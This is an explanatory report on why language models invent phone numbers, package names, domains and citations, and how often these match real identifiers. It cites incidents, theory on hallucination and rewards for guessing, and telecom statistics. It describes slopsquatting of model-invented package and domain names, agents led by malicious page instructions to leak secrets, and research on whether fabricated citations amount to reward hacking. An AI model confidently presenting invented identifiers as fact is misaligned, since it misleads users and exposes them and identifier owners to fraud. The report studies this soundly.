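# When AI-Invented Phone Numbers, Package Names and Citations Turn Out to Be Real

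## What does it mean for an invented identifier to be real?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes make up phone numbers, web addresses, software package names and court citations, and some of these turn out to belong to somebody. In June 2025, a man in the UK asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp how to contact a train company, and it gave him a private individual's phone number. *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, describes the case but does not establish whether the assistant made the number up or reproduced it from some source.

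### Identifiers and what they lead to

An identifier is a string that picks out one thing, such as a phone line, a bank account, a piece of software or a court judgment. Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, wrote in a draft of the standard for web addresses that an identifier carries the information needed to distinguish a thing "from all other things within its scope of identification". The thing need not be online, and his examples include people, companies and bound library books. Scope matters because the same ten digits could be an American phone number or the code on the back of an old paperback, and readers need to know the kind of identifier to tell which. The set of all valid identifiers of one kind is called a namespace.

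Software has unusually clear namespaces. A package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, is a public store from which programmers install ready-made code by name. The install command fetches whatever package has exactly the name the programmer types. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented package names, excludes any name that a registry would reject, such as one with a space in it. Such a string is outside the namespace, so no package can ever have that name and nobody can install the wrong thing by typing it. In Python, the name a program uses to load a package may differ from the name PyPI lists it under, so a string can be correct in the loading line and wrong in the install command. The study therefore counts a string as a possible invention only if a model offered it as something to install, or if it matches no real package in either role.

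Lawyers have an older system for identifying court decisions, which are printed in series of volumes called case reporters. A citation gives the volume, the reporter and the page on which the decision begins. "410 U.S. 113" means page 113 of volume 410 of the United States Reports, where *Roe v. Wade* starts. Nobody can claim an unused citation the way almost anybody can claim an unused package name, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

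An identifier resolves if dialing, opening, installing or looking it up leads to something that exists. The term comes from computer networks. The DOI Foundation's *Resolution* describes a process in which a network service receives an identifier and returns current information about the thing it identifies, such as its web address. (A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a lasting code that publishers attach to journal articles.) This process does not test whether the article is the one the reader was looking for. An existence check likewise tests only whether an identifier resolves to anything, while an identity check, which is usually much harder to carry out, tests whether it resolves to the intended thing.

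Hallucination is the usual word for output that a model presents as fact but that is false or made up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Each was still the birthday of a great many other people. Any date would have been, because the namespace of birthdays is tiny and its occupancy, meaning the share of a namespace that is in use, is 100 per cent.

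In this report, an invented identifier is "real" if it matches something that exists. The answer that contains it can still be false. If an AI invents a phone number for a train company and a stranger picks up, the number is real, but the claim that it belongs to the train company is as false as it would be if the line were dead.

### Where an invented identifier leads

An invented identifier may lead nowhere, or it may already belong to someone when the model produces it, which makes it an accidental match. It may also lead nowhere until somebody registers it to receive traffic meant for something else. This practice is called squatting, or slopsquatting when the identifier is a package name that models tend to invent.

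In a small experiment reported in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders, then looked for every source it cited. Of the 176 citations, 35 were to publications that do not exist. GPT-4o had supplied DOIs for 33 of these. Twelve of those DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated topics.

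*Phantom Squatting*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an example of squatting. On 8 March 2026 the team's software, which questions language models about well-known brands, collected 13 web addresses on an unregistered domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March an attacker registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that harvested card details and identity documents. Unit 42 takes this as a sign that the attacker and the models arrived at the name in the same way. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The attacker built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant, which does not show that a model proposed the domain, since someone who wants to impersonate a postal shop can think of an obvious name unaided.

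Another of the team's cases is harder to categorize. On 1 April 2025, criminals registered a domain imitating a large bank in the United Arab Emirates, and the team's models produced the same domain 11 months later. An attacker owned the domain, but the match was accidental because the name was already taken when the models produced it. This distinction makes no difference to a customer who follows the link, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether attackers are exploiting the names that language models tend to invent or simply choosing the same ones.

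Published counts do not always separate these cases either. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a test that asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 domains the models named, 64 belonged to the right brand, 5 belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or empty. Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing sites, describes all 28 as open to takeover. This is true of an unregistered domain, which anyone can buy for a few dollars, but a parked domain already has an owner, who may not be willing to sell.

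Whether an attacker can claim an invented identifier that isn't in use depends on who assigns identifiers of that type. Phone companies assign phone numbers and publishers obtain DOIs through agencies, so an attacker usually can't choose a particular one. Package names and web domains go to whoever asks first, so an attacker can register one that an AI invented.

### Invented or misattributed

Some wrong identifiers are misattributed rather than invented. A model may take a real phone number from its training text or a web search and attach it to the wrong party. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) tested several chatbots on himself. When he asked ChatGPT for another number for a Matt Novak in California, it gave him the number of a different Matt Novak, in the Los Angeles area. Earlier, it had given him an outdated but correctly attributed number, apparently from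 a records request he had filed in 2016.

The same thing happens with web addresses. Netcraft observed an incident in which someone asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, and the top suggestion was a free web page made to look like the bank's. The search had found an existing page, but the answer wrongly identified it as Wells Fargo's.

Misattribution somewhat complicates the definition of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative to their own definition, in which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The choice hardly matters for their purposes, since a false statement cannot be grounded in training data that contain only truths. This reasoning works less well for a bare phone number than for a whole statement, because the digits can come straight from the training text while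 the statement about whose they are has no basis. A single citation can also be partly grounded. Linardon and colleagues found that among 135 genuine works for which GPT-4o gave a DOI, 51 had a wrong one. Many of those 51 works were correctly named, but the DOIs given for them led elsewhere or nowhere.

An outsider often cannot tell an invented number from a misattributed one. The digits do not show where they came from, and the companies do not publish their training data in full. A failed web search proves little, because the page that once carried the number may no longer exist. Futurism reported that Meta's chatbot kept giving strangers the number of a Business Insider journalist, but said that how or why it happened remained unclear. The word "leaks" in the title of the OECD's entry on the train company slightly prejudges the matter, because it fits a stored number better than a guessed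 one.

Sometimes there are clues to whether an AI system invented an identifier or copied it from a source. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reported that customers of pharmacies and shops had contacted a Spanish engineer by mistake at least eight times in three months. Investigators had not yet found the source of the error. But Google's and OpenAI's systems had both given out his number, and two independent guesses at nine digits would almost never match. A shared source, perhaps a faulty listing on a website, seems much more likely than invention.

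Agreement is weaker evidence for names, because they consist of predictable words. Unit 42 found that models from two companies often invented the same non-existent domain. Repeating the question does not help much either. Answers that change each time, like the three birthdays, suggest guessing, but consistent answers do not prove memory, since the models produced some of the invented domains even with their randomness set close to zero.

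Dates are better evidence. The two models in the Unit 42 study came out in April and June 2025, and the team argues that they cannot have learned domains that attackers registered later. This argument is persuasive for a name first registered in 2026, but it does not cover the domain imitating the Emirati bank, which dates from 1 April 2025. It is also weak for a domain imitating a regional European bank, because the team detected a re-registration. That name had been registered before, so the training text could have contained it.

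Whether a chatbot copied a phone number from a web page or made it up matters in practice to the person who keeps getting the calls, because there is a page to correct only if the chatbot copied the number.

### Who can be hurt

The most obvious victim is the user who trusts the identifier, who may lose only a few minutes calling a dead number or may type a password into a stranger's website. The identifier's owner can also be harmed, usually without having done anything to cause the mistake, such as the Spanish engineer who hears from other people's customers or a business that receives another company's visitors. In squatting, the owner is the attacker, and the user is the one harmed.

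The third is the system that acts on the identifier, and whoever runs that system. An agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions, such as running commands, downloading files or sending messages. People often give agents incomplete instructions. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a programmer may ask for a software project by its short name and leave the agent to fill in the owner's name and fetch the result. A person who follows a link to a fake login page still has to enter something before any harm is done, and may notice that the page looks odd. But an agent, as Unit 42 points out, can fetch a page, follow malicious instructions on it and send out secrets without any human decision in between.

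For all three, an identifier that leads nowhere is often the safer error, because the failure is visible. The DOI Foundation's server responds to an unknown code with a page headed "DOI Name Not Found", which gives the reader at least a reason to doubt the citation. If the code leads to a real article in a real journal, the reader has to read enough of it to see that it is the wrong one, and a reader who checks only that the link works will be reassured. Similarly, work can continue after the wrong software package installs successfully, whereas a failed installation would have stopped it.

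The safety of a web address that leads nowhere depends on whether an outsider can register its domain. Unit 42 collected 2.1 million web addresses using questions designed to draw out inventions, and 37 per cent led nowhere. About half of those were made-up pages on genuine sites, where a visitor reaches the real company's server and no outsider can take over the address. But the team also counted roughly 250,000 unregistered domains, each of which fails visibly only until someone buys it.

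## Why do language models invent identifiers?

A language model produces an invented phone number the same way it produces a real one. It generates text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or short runs of digits. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Without a search tool, the software doesn't look the number up in a directory.

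### Format and digits

Suppose someone asks a language model for the number of a small plumbing firm in Manhattan. Once the answer reaches "You can call them on", a phone number is by far the most likely continuation. The area code 212 is likely because it appears next to many Manhattan addresses in the training text, and the layout of three digits, a hyphen and four more digits is even more likely. But the firm's name, trade and street do not determine the seven digits after the area code, so the model can get them right only by a lucky guess or if training left a trace of that particular number. Without such a trace, the probability spreads over many digits and none stands out, but the software still picks one. The reader cannot tell from the answer whether a digit had a 10 per cent chance or a 99 per cent chance.

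Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how well models reproduce the different parts of an identifier. They took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify machines on the internet) from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They gave the words just before each one to Pythia, a family of models trained on the same collection. The largest model tested reproduced the area code for 12 of 61 phone numbers (19.67 per cent) and the remaining digits for 2 (3.28 per cent). These rates are rough because the sample is so small. Some of the 12 may not reflect memory, since a place name in the preceding text would be enough to suggest an area code. For IP addresses, the success rate fell from 32 per cent for the first of the four groups of digits to 20 per cent for the last.

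Court citations are also partly predictable. Their layout is fixed and there are few reporter abbreviations, but the volume and page depend on when the court ruled and how much space earlier cases filled. Package names are less arbitrary, because programmers usually choose names that describe what the code does. A model can therefore get a package name right without having stored it, and its wrong answers still sound plausible.

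### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models would invent facts even if everything in their training text were true. Their proof is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

Any language model can be used to sort true statements from plausible false ones if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of falsehoods in a model's own output is at least about twice its error rate when sorting an equal mix of the two, minus some corrections that are usually small. Misspellings are easy to tell from correct spellings, so pretrained models seldom misspell words. But nothing distinguishes a stranger's true birthday from the 364 false ones, so a model that has no record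 of it will usually produce a false one.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, and call their share of all the training examples the singleton rate. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 per cent of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday the text never gave. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others are missing from the text. The model doesn't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong, since it may have memorized them all.

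For arbitrary facts, the resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The last term, δ, is miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the model assigns and the frequencies in the text. If there are 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears only once, then s is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would then give a wrong birthday at least 18 per cent of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone would be 0.90, making the bound useless.

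The bound assumes that each correct answer is random, independent of the others and can be written only one way, and that questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Users who ask mostly about obscure people should therefore expect more errors than the bound gives. The bound also assumes good calibration, which pretraining encourages. A model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong but is badly calibrated, which is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained.

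The assumption of randomness fits the last digits of a phone number much better than it fits a package name. *Innovation* (2026) raises a related problem with the first version of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala published in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Once the training text is large enough, that version no longer rules anything out unless one also assumes, roughly, that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than any other. This is doubtful for names, because a name that follows the usual conventions is much more likely to exist than one that does not. The bound therefore cannot predict how often models invent package names. Some experimental evidence supports the theory for facts that do fit the assumptions. Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training material was new in simulations, and hallucination changed as the theory predicts, according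 to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026).

Citations are an awkward case for the theory. Researchers list their publications on websites and CVs, and other researchers cite them, so relatively few references should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of the argument published in *Nature*, acknowledge this and suggest that the cause may lie in the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) is part of a line of theory that treats limited storage as the main cause. On this account, a model too small to store every fact exactly does best for its size by keeping a compressed record that also includes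 some falsehoods. This would explain errors about facts that were in the training text, which the count of singletons leaves out.

### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant, and this stage could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has all but the last four digits of a phone number, a random guess has one chance in 10,000 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

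Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so guessing can persist even if nobody wants it. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

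Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this emphasis on incentives. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, always continues a text according to statistical patterns and cannot detect internally that it has run out of facts. On this view, "I don't know" is just a learned phrase, and only an outside check can eliminate inventions. Their evidence is a system they built that compares a model's answers with a structured store of facts and withholds any it cannot confirm. Its success shows that an outside check works where such a store exists, but not that better incentives would fail. A learned "I don't know" would still serve users well if it appeared at the right moments. The two sides also disagree less than the rebuttal suggests, since Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors to pretraining and use incentives to explain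 why the errors persist.

The main disagreement is over whether a model's probabilities can be used to tell when it lacks the answer. They seem to be a crude guide. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 per cent of the time. Withholding its doubtful answers can reduce this to 5 per cent, but that requires discarding 52 per cent of its correct answers too.

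Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive account on citations, using 900 questions and 12 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8 per cent before post-training and 56.7 per cent after. Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate much more, while models that had only been pretrained fabricated slightly less. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect.

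We would expect these results if post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. But before running the experiment, Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions where fabrication was most tempting, and it did not. Naboulsi acknowledges a simpler explanation, that post-training teaches models to do what users ask, so a user who asks for citations gets citations. Deciding between these explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

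### Why the same inventions recur

The probabilities depend on the text so far, so asking the same model the same question produces the same probabilities each time, and only the token picked varies. If an invented package name has a probability of 40 per cent, about 40 of every 100 people who ask the question will get it. If the software always picks the most likely token, everyone will get the same answer. But if 10,000 endings of a phone number are equally likely, two users have a one in 10,000 chance of getting the same ending. Invented names are therefore much more predictable than invented digits, and anyone can estimate which name the next user will get by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

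Language models assign higher probability to names that follow conventions. Many add-ons for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites in Python, have names that start with "django-" and end with the feature they provide. A model that has learned this convention can correctly name an add-on that hardly appears in its training text, but it can also invent a name for an add-on that nobody has written.

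Models from different companies learn these conventions from much the same public code and web pages. When a convention suggests one obvious name, several models are likely to invent it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* lists 104 package names that all five models in its test invented, and Spira and colleagues found that wrong guesses about who owns a software project also recur across models. Shared training text is the most plausible reason, though outsiders cannot confirm this for commercial models.

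A model can also produce a correct identifier that it has never encountered by following the convention used to create it, such as an employer's format for email addresses. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted multilingual models with people's names and looked for their email addresses in the output. The largest model sometimes worked out an address from the name and a common pattern, such as first name, dot, last name, whether or not that address was in its training text.

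### Numbers from old web pages

A phone number can remain in a model long after the web page that contained it is deleted. A crawler copies the page, the copy enters a collection of training text, and training on that text slightly adjusts the model's weights, the values that determine its probabilities. Deleting the page does not change the weights, so years later a question that resembles the original passage may make the old digits the most likely continuation.

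Researchers call a string k-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from a model and it appears in at most k training documents. For a number posted on only one page, k equals 1. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) tests methods of extracting training text from the open model GPT-Neo, using 100-token passages that each appear in only one training document. Such a passage can still contain a phone number that appears elsewhere, so these tests do not isolate the effect of posting a number once.

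Researchers disagree about how often models reproduce personal data. In the Pythia experiment, Subramani and colleagues found that the largest model reproduced 13.6 per cent of the 483 identifiers exactly and the smallest 2.7 per cent. Email addresses accounted for much of the difference, and larger models were not consistently better at reproducing phone numbers. One possible reason is that the Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses but only about 300,000 American and Canadian phone numbers.

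Luo and colleagues found far less memorization and argue that earlier studies counted answers as memorized when the model had taken them from hints in the prompt. They tested three models in 32 languages, giving each model the 100 tokens that came before a phone number or email address in its training text. The largest model reproduced 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers and 1.08 per cent of the email addresses. In many of the successful phone cases, the prompt already contained most of the number, for example in a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Without such hints, the success rate fell almost to zero. Prompts built around a person's name recovered the phone number less than once in 10,000 attempts.

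Luo and colleagues' evidence on phone numbers is better because they controlled for these hints and Subramani and colleagues did not. But the largest model in either study has 13 billion parameters (adjustable values, including the model's weights), while DeepSeek-V3, which failed the birthday question, has about 600 billion. Larger Pythia models reproduced more email addresses than smaller ones, so results from small models may understate what current chatbots can reproduce.

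Models can also invent identifiers when they recall only part of a real one. A model that reproduces a phone number's area code but guesses the rest will generate a number in the right region that may belong to somebody else.

### What web search changes

Many chatbots now search the web before answering and add the results to the model's input, so the model can copy digits from a page instead of generating them from its weights. Models are good at this kind of copying, as the near-identical fax numbers suggest. A wrong answer is then more likely to be a misattributed number than an invented one. The page may be out of date, describe a company with a similar name, or be fake, like the Wells Fargo page that Perplexity recommended.

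These errors also tend to be more consistent than guessed digits, which vary from user to user, because everyone whose search leads to the same faulty listing gets the same number. This may have happened with the Spanish engineer's number.

Search does not stop models from inventing identifiers either. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in commercial legal research tools that consult a database of cases before answering. A tool can fail to retrieve the right case even when it is in the database. Some questions also have no answer that a search could find, such as a request for the phone number of someone who has never published it. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy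 will never reach 100 per cent, however large the model or good its search, because some questions are unanswerable.

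## How likely is an invented identifier to belong to someone already?

The chance of an accidental match depends on which strings a model tends to invent and which strings are in use. Let q(x) be the probability that a given invention is the string x, and let u(x) be 1 if x is in use and 0 if it is not. Then

P(match) = Σ q(x) · u(x)

where the sum runs over every string x that the model might write. This adds up the probabilities of all the inventions that somebody already owns.

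If a model is equally likely to invent any of the N strings in a namespace, q(x) is 1/N for every string, and the sum equals the occupancy, the fraction of strings in use. If some strings are more likely than others, the sum is higher than the occupancy when the likely strings are mostly in use and lower when they are mostly free. The difference is N times the covariance of q and u, which measures how much they vary together.

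An invented identifier is more likely to be in use if the model copies something that live identifiers have in common, such as an area code or a familiar naming pattern. Copying can also lower the chance, as when a model imitates the numbers beginning 555-01 that American phone companies set aside for films and novels, which reach nobody. Favoring some identifiers over others does not raise the chance by itself. If a model always gives the same made-up number and we know nothing else about that number, the best estimate of the chance that it is in use is still the share of all possible numbers that are in use.

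### Phone numbers

Phone companies in the United States have to report twice a year how many of their numbers are in use. *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), from the federal telecoms regulator, the FCC, adds up the reports for the end of 2024. The companies held 1,787 million ordinary geographic numbers, and customers had 1,038 million of them, or 58.1 per cent. (The summary gives 53.1 per cent in one line, which doesn't match the tables.) The share rose slowly from 47.9 per cent in June 2010 to 53.6 per cent in June 2024, then rose 4.5 points in six months, so part of the latest rise may come from a change in reporting.

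The share of phone numbers assigned to customers varies widely by area code and type of company. In South Carolina's area code 821, which opened in August 2024, companies had assigned 0.4 per cent of their numbers to customers. In California's 657, they had assigned 83.3 per cent. Mobile companies had assigned 79.7 per cent of their numbers, compared with 38.0 per cent for traditional local phone companies.

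If the model making up a number for a Manhattan plumber wrote ten random digits, it would hit an assigned American number about 10 per cent of the time, since about a tenth of the 10 billion possible strings are assigned. But the model will probably get the area code 212 right, and customers hold about 4.98 million numbers with that code. If the other seven digits are random, the chance is 50 per cent. Local numbers in the US do not start with 0 or 1, and a model that has learned this chooses among 8 million strings, which raises the chance to 62 per cent. If it also follows the area code with three digits that are in service there, the chance is about 64 per cent, so most of the increase from 10 per cent comes from getting the area code right.

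Numbers in use also cluster within an area code. The FCC now hands out many numbers in blocks of 1,000 instead of 10,000, and customers have 61.7 per cent of the numbers in those smaller blocks. The FCC calculates that the share would have been 32.0 per cent if companies had received blocks of 10,000. Pollsters who dial random numbers have used this clustering since the 1970s. When a random number reaches a household, they try others that differ only in the last two digits, because those are more likely to reach households too. For the same reason, if a model reproduces all but the last two digits of a real number, the number it invents is more likely to be in use than a random one.

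An assigned number does not always reach a person. The FCC's *Voice Telephone Services* counts 473 million phone connections in June 2025, 395 million of them mobile. There are more than twice as many assigned numbers as connections, partly because an office may have hundreds of numbers for a few lines. If each connection had only one number, about 26 per cent of the numbers that companies hold would lead to a connection. A made-up number with a live prefix probably has a 26 to 58 per cent chance of reaching somebody.

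The likelihood also changes over time, because a phone number that was out of use when the chatbot wrote it may have an owner by the time somebody dials it. When a customer gives up a number, the phone company keeps it out of use for up to 90 days, or up to a year if the customer was a business, and can then give it to someone else. At the end of 2024, 72 million numbers were in this waiting period.

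Toll-free numbers, which companies often publish for customer service, are scarcer. Of the 7,870,094 numbers in the original 800 range, 7,812,074 were working at the end of 2024 and only 17 were available. A chatbot that makes up an 800 number for an airline will almost certainly give out another business's number. Across all seven toll-free codes, 78 per cent of numbers were working.

British figures are much less reliable. Ofcom's *Promoting efficient use of geographic telephone numbers* (2016), a consultation by the UK regulator, assumes that 54 per cent of the landline numbers that phone companies hold have an active customer. This is an industry average from the rules of a charging scheme, and Ofcom did not get a newer one from its own sample of companies. By January 2012, companies held 87 per cent of the numbers in most of the area codes with the worst shortages. A made-up local number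 there would have had roughly a 47 per cent chance (0.87 × 0.54) of reaching a customer.

That estimate is probably too high today. Ofcom's *Telecommunications market data update Q1 2026* counts 20.7 million landlines, 12 per cent fewer than a year earlier, although some customers who gave up landlines may have kept their numbers when they switched to internet calling. In its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom said it had no yearly figures for phone numbers in use and could not see how companies distribute the numbers it gives them.

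These figures all describe the phone system, not how often chatbots invent numbers. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* comes closer to measuring that. Seer, a marketing agency that sells advice on how brands appear in AI answers, asked seven AI search tools 178 questions about companies' phone numbers. The tools gave a number 91 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent of the numbers matched the company's customer service pages.

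The overall error rate of 36 per cent is probably too high, since a hotel chain may have several working lines that its service page does not list. Seer's accuracy figures for individual tools run from 68 to 89 per cent, which cannot average to the overall 64 per cent, so they must rest on a different measure. When a tool cited a web page, the number appeared on that page 93 per cent of the time, so most of the wrong numbers were probably copied from bad listings, not made up. Seer did not check who owned the wrong numbers, so its test gives no match rate.

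Suppose a chatbot gives Americans 10 million phone numbers a month and makes up the last digits of 1 in 100. (Both figures are hypothetical.) If all 100,000 made-up numbers have live prefixes, up to 58,000 of them belong to a customer, and by the lower estimate 26,000 connect. If the digits are spread evenly, only about three pairs of these numbers will be the same, so tens of thousands of people could each get one or two wrong calls. Hardly anyone would trace those calls to a chatbot. If the chatbot instead copied a faulty listing, the same calls would all go to one person, who would certainly notice. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to how common accidental matches are.

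### Cryptocurrency addresses and other random codes

Some namespaces are so large that an accidental match is practically impossible. An address on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, is a 160-bit number, which people usually write as 40 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. There are 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible addresses. If a billion of them are in use, the chance that a random one is in use is about 7 in 10^40. Even if a billion people each asked for a billion made-up addresses, the chance of a single match would be less than 1 in 10^21.

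An invented identifier that belongs to nobody can still cost someone money. Ethereum accepts payments to any valid address, even if nobody has the key needed to spend the money, so someone who pays such an address loses the money.

The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to produce any address, which is not the case. The model would have to give each of the 16 characters the same probability at each of the 40 positions, and nothing in ordinary training encourages this. The training text repeats some addresses many times because popular services publish them, and it includes made-up examples from manuals with runs such as 1234. Common runs also have their own tokens, so strings would not be equally likely even if all tokens were. Chatbot software also often discards the least likely tokens before it picks one, which rules out many strings.

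A model's preference for certain characters can make some addresses far more likely than others. If it gave one character a 50 per cent chance at every position, its most likely address would have a probability of about one in a trillion, compared with less than one in 10^48 if all characters were equally likely. This hardly affects the chance of matching a stranger's wallet, because wallet software generates addresses from random keys, so addresses in use have no pattern for the model to reproduce. The main exception is an address that the model remembers from its training text, which is a misattributed identifier.

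Unevenness matters more when models also create the identifiers that people use. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a random device ID and uses it. Another programmer who later asks for the same kind of ID gets one from the same uneven distribution, so the two IDs are far more likely to match than if every possible ID were equally likely. In the formula, q and u are then highest for the same IDs. Programmers can avoid this by having the model call a random number generator instead of making up the ID itself.

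### Article numbers

An invented DOI can be far more likely to match a real article than occupancy suggests. A DOI consists of a prefix that belongs to a publisher or other registrant, a slash, and a suffix that the registrant chooses. The suffix can be almost any string of almost any length, so occupancy is close to zero. If models spread their inventions evenly across the possible DOIs, an invented one would practically never work. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, however, 21 of the 33 DOIs (64 per cent) that GPT-4o gave for nonexistent publications opened a real article.

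Invented citations are made of real parts, which probably explains why their DOIs can open real articles. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes earlier research in which every fabricated citation named a real journal. A model that names a real journal can also copy the publisher's prefix and the format of the journal's other DOIs, many of which end in a running number. The DOI of the article by Linardon and colleagues, for example, is 10.2196/80371. Nearby numbers in such a series often belong to other articles, so a guess that follows the format has a good chance of opening one.

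*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which tests references written in a common file format, reports one wrong DOI that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave for a seldom-cited item in a supplement to a cancer journal. The DOI combined another publisher's prefix, the abbreviation of a urology journal and a five-digit number, and each part follows a real convention.

Matches should be even more common where the whole identifier is a single running number. PubMed, the main index of medical research, numbers its records this way, so most numbers below the latest one belong to a record. In 2023, Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT for references on a medical topic and got five, all with titles that do not exist. The references' PubMed numbers belonged to unrelated papers, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*. Five references are too few to establish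 a rate, but the result is what we would expect from sequential numbering. Sequential account numbers and page numbers in volumes of court decisions are also mostly in use, for similar reasons.

The 64 per cent figure is also uncertain. With 33 cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 78 per cent, and that is too narrow because the cases come from only six conversations with one model and are not independent. The number of matches per review also depends on how often the model invents publications. GPT-4o made up 6 per cent of its citations on major depression, a heavily studied topic, but 28 per cent on binge eating disorder and 29 per cent on body dysmorphic disorder. Readers of the reviews on less familiar topics were therefore more likely to find a false citation with a working link.

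Some of the 21 DOIs may have been remembered instead of invented. Models strongly favor famous papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* describes a study in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references, and about 90 per cent of those that existed were among the most-cited tenth of their field. A model could easily attach a famous article's DOI to a title it has made up. Much higher citation counts for the 21 articles than for others in the same journals would suggest memory, while typical counts would make guessing more likely.

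*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that cited a nonexistent work on learning from a few examples and gave it a valid number from the preprint server arXiv. That number belongs to a very widely cited survey of prompting methods by Liu and colleagues. ArXiv numbers consist of the year, the month and a running count, so almost any guess up to the month's last submission matches some paper. But a random guess would be very unlikely to match one of the month's best-known papers, on a related topic, so the AI seems to have remembered the number.

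*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classifies 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025 by their main fault. For 4 of them, that fault was a valid identifier that opens an unrelated paper. This does not show that the match rate has fallen from 64 per cent, because some of the 100 may have had no identifier, and a citation with a misleading link could be in another category if it had a worse fault. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks references, cannot be used to work out a match rate, because it puts dead identifiers and those belonging to another work in the same category.

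There is better evidence that some newer tools invent fewer references. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examines 641 references that AI tools produced and human researchers had not found. Only 22, or 3 per cent, were to nonexistent papers. Google's Gemini produced 21 of these, and ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches the web at length before answering, produced none. Another 408 were to real papers but had at least one wrong detail, though 399 of those included a working DOI or link to the right paper. Accidental matches must have been rare in this sample because the tools invented so few papers.

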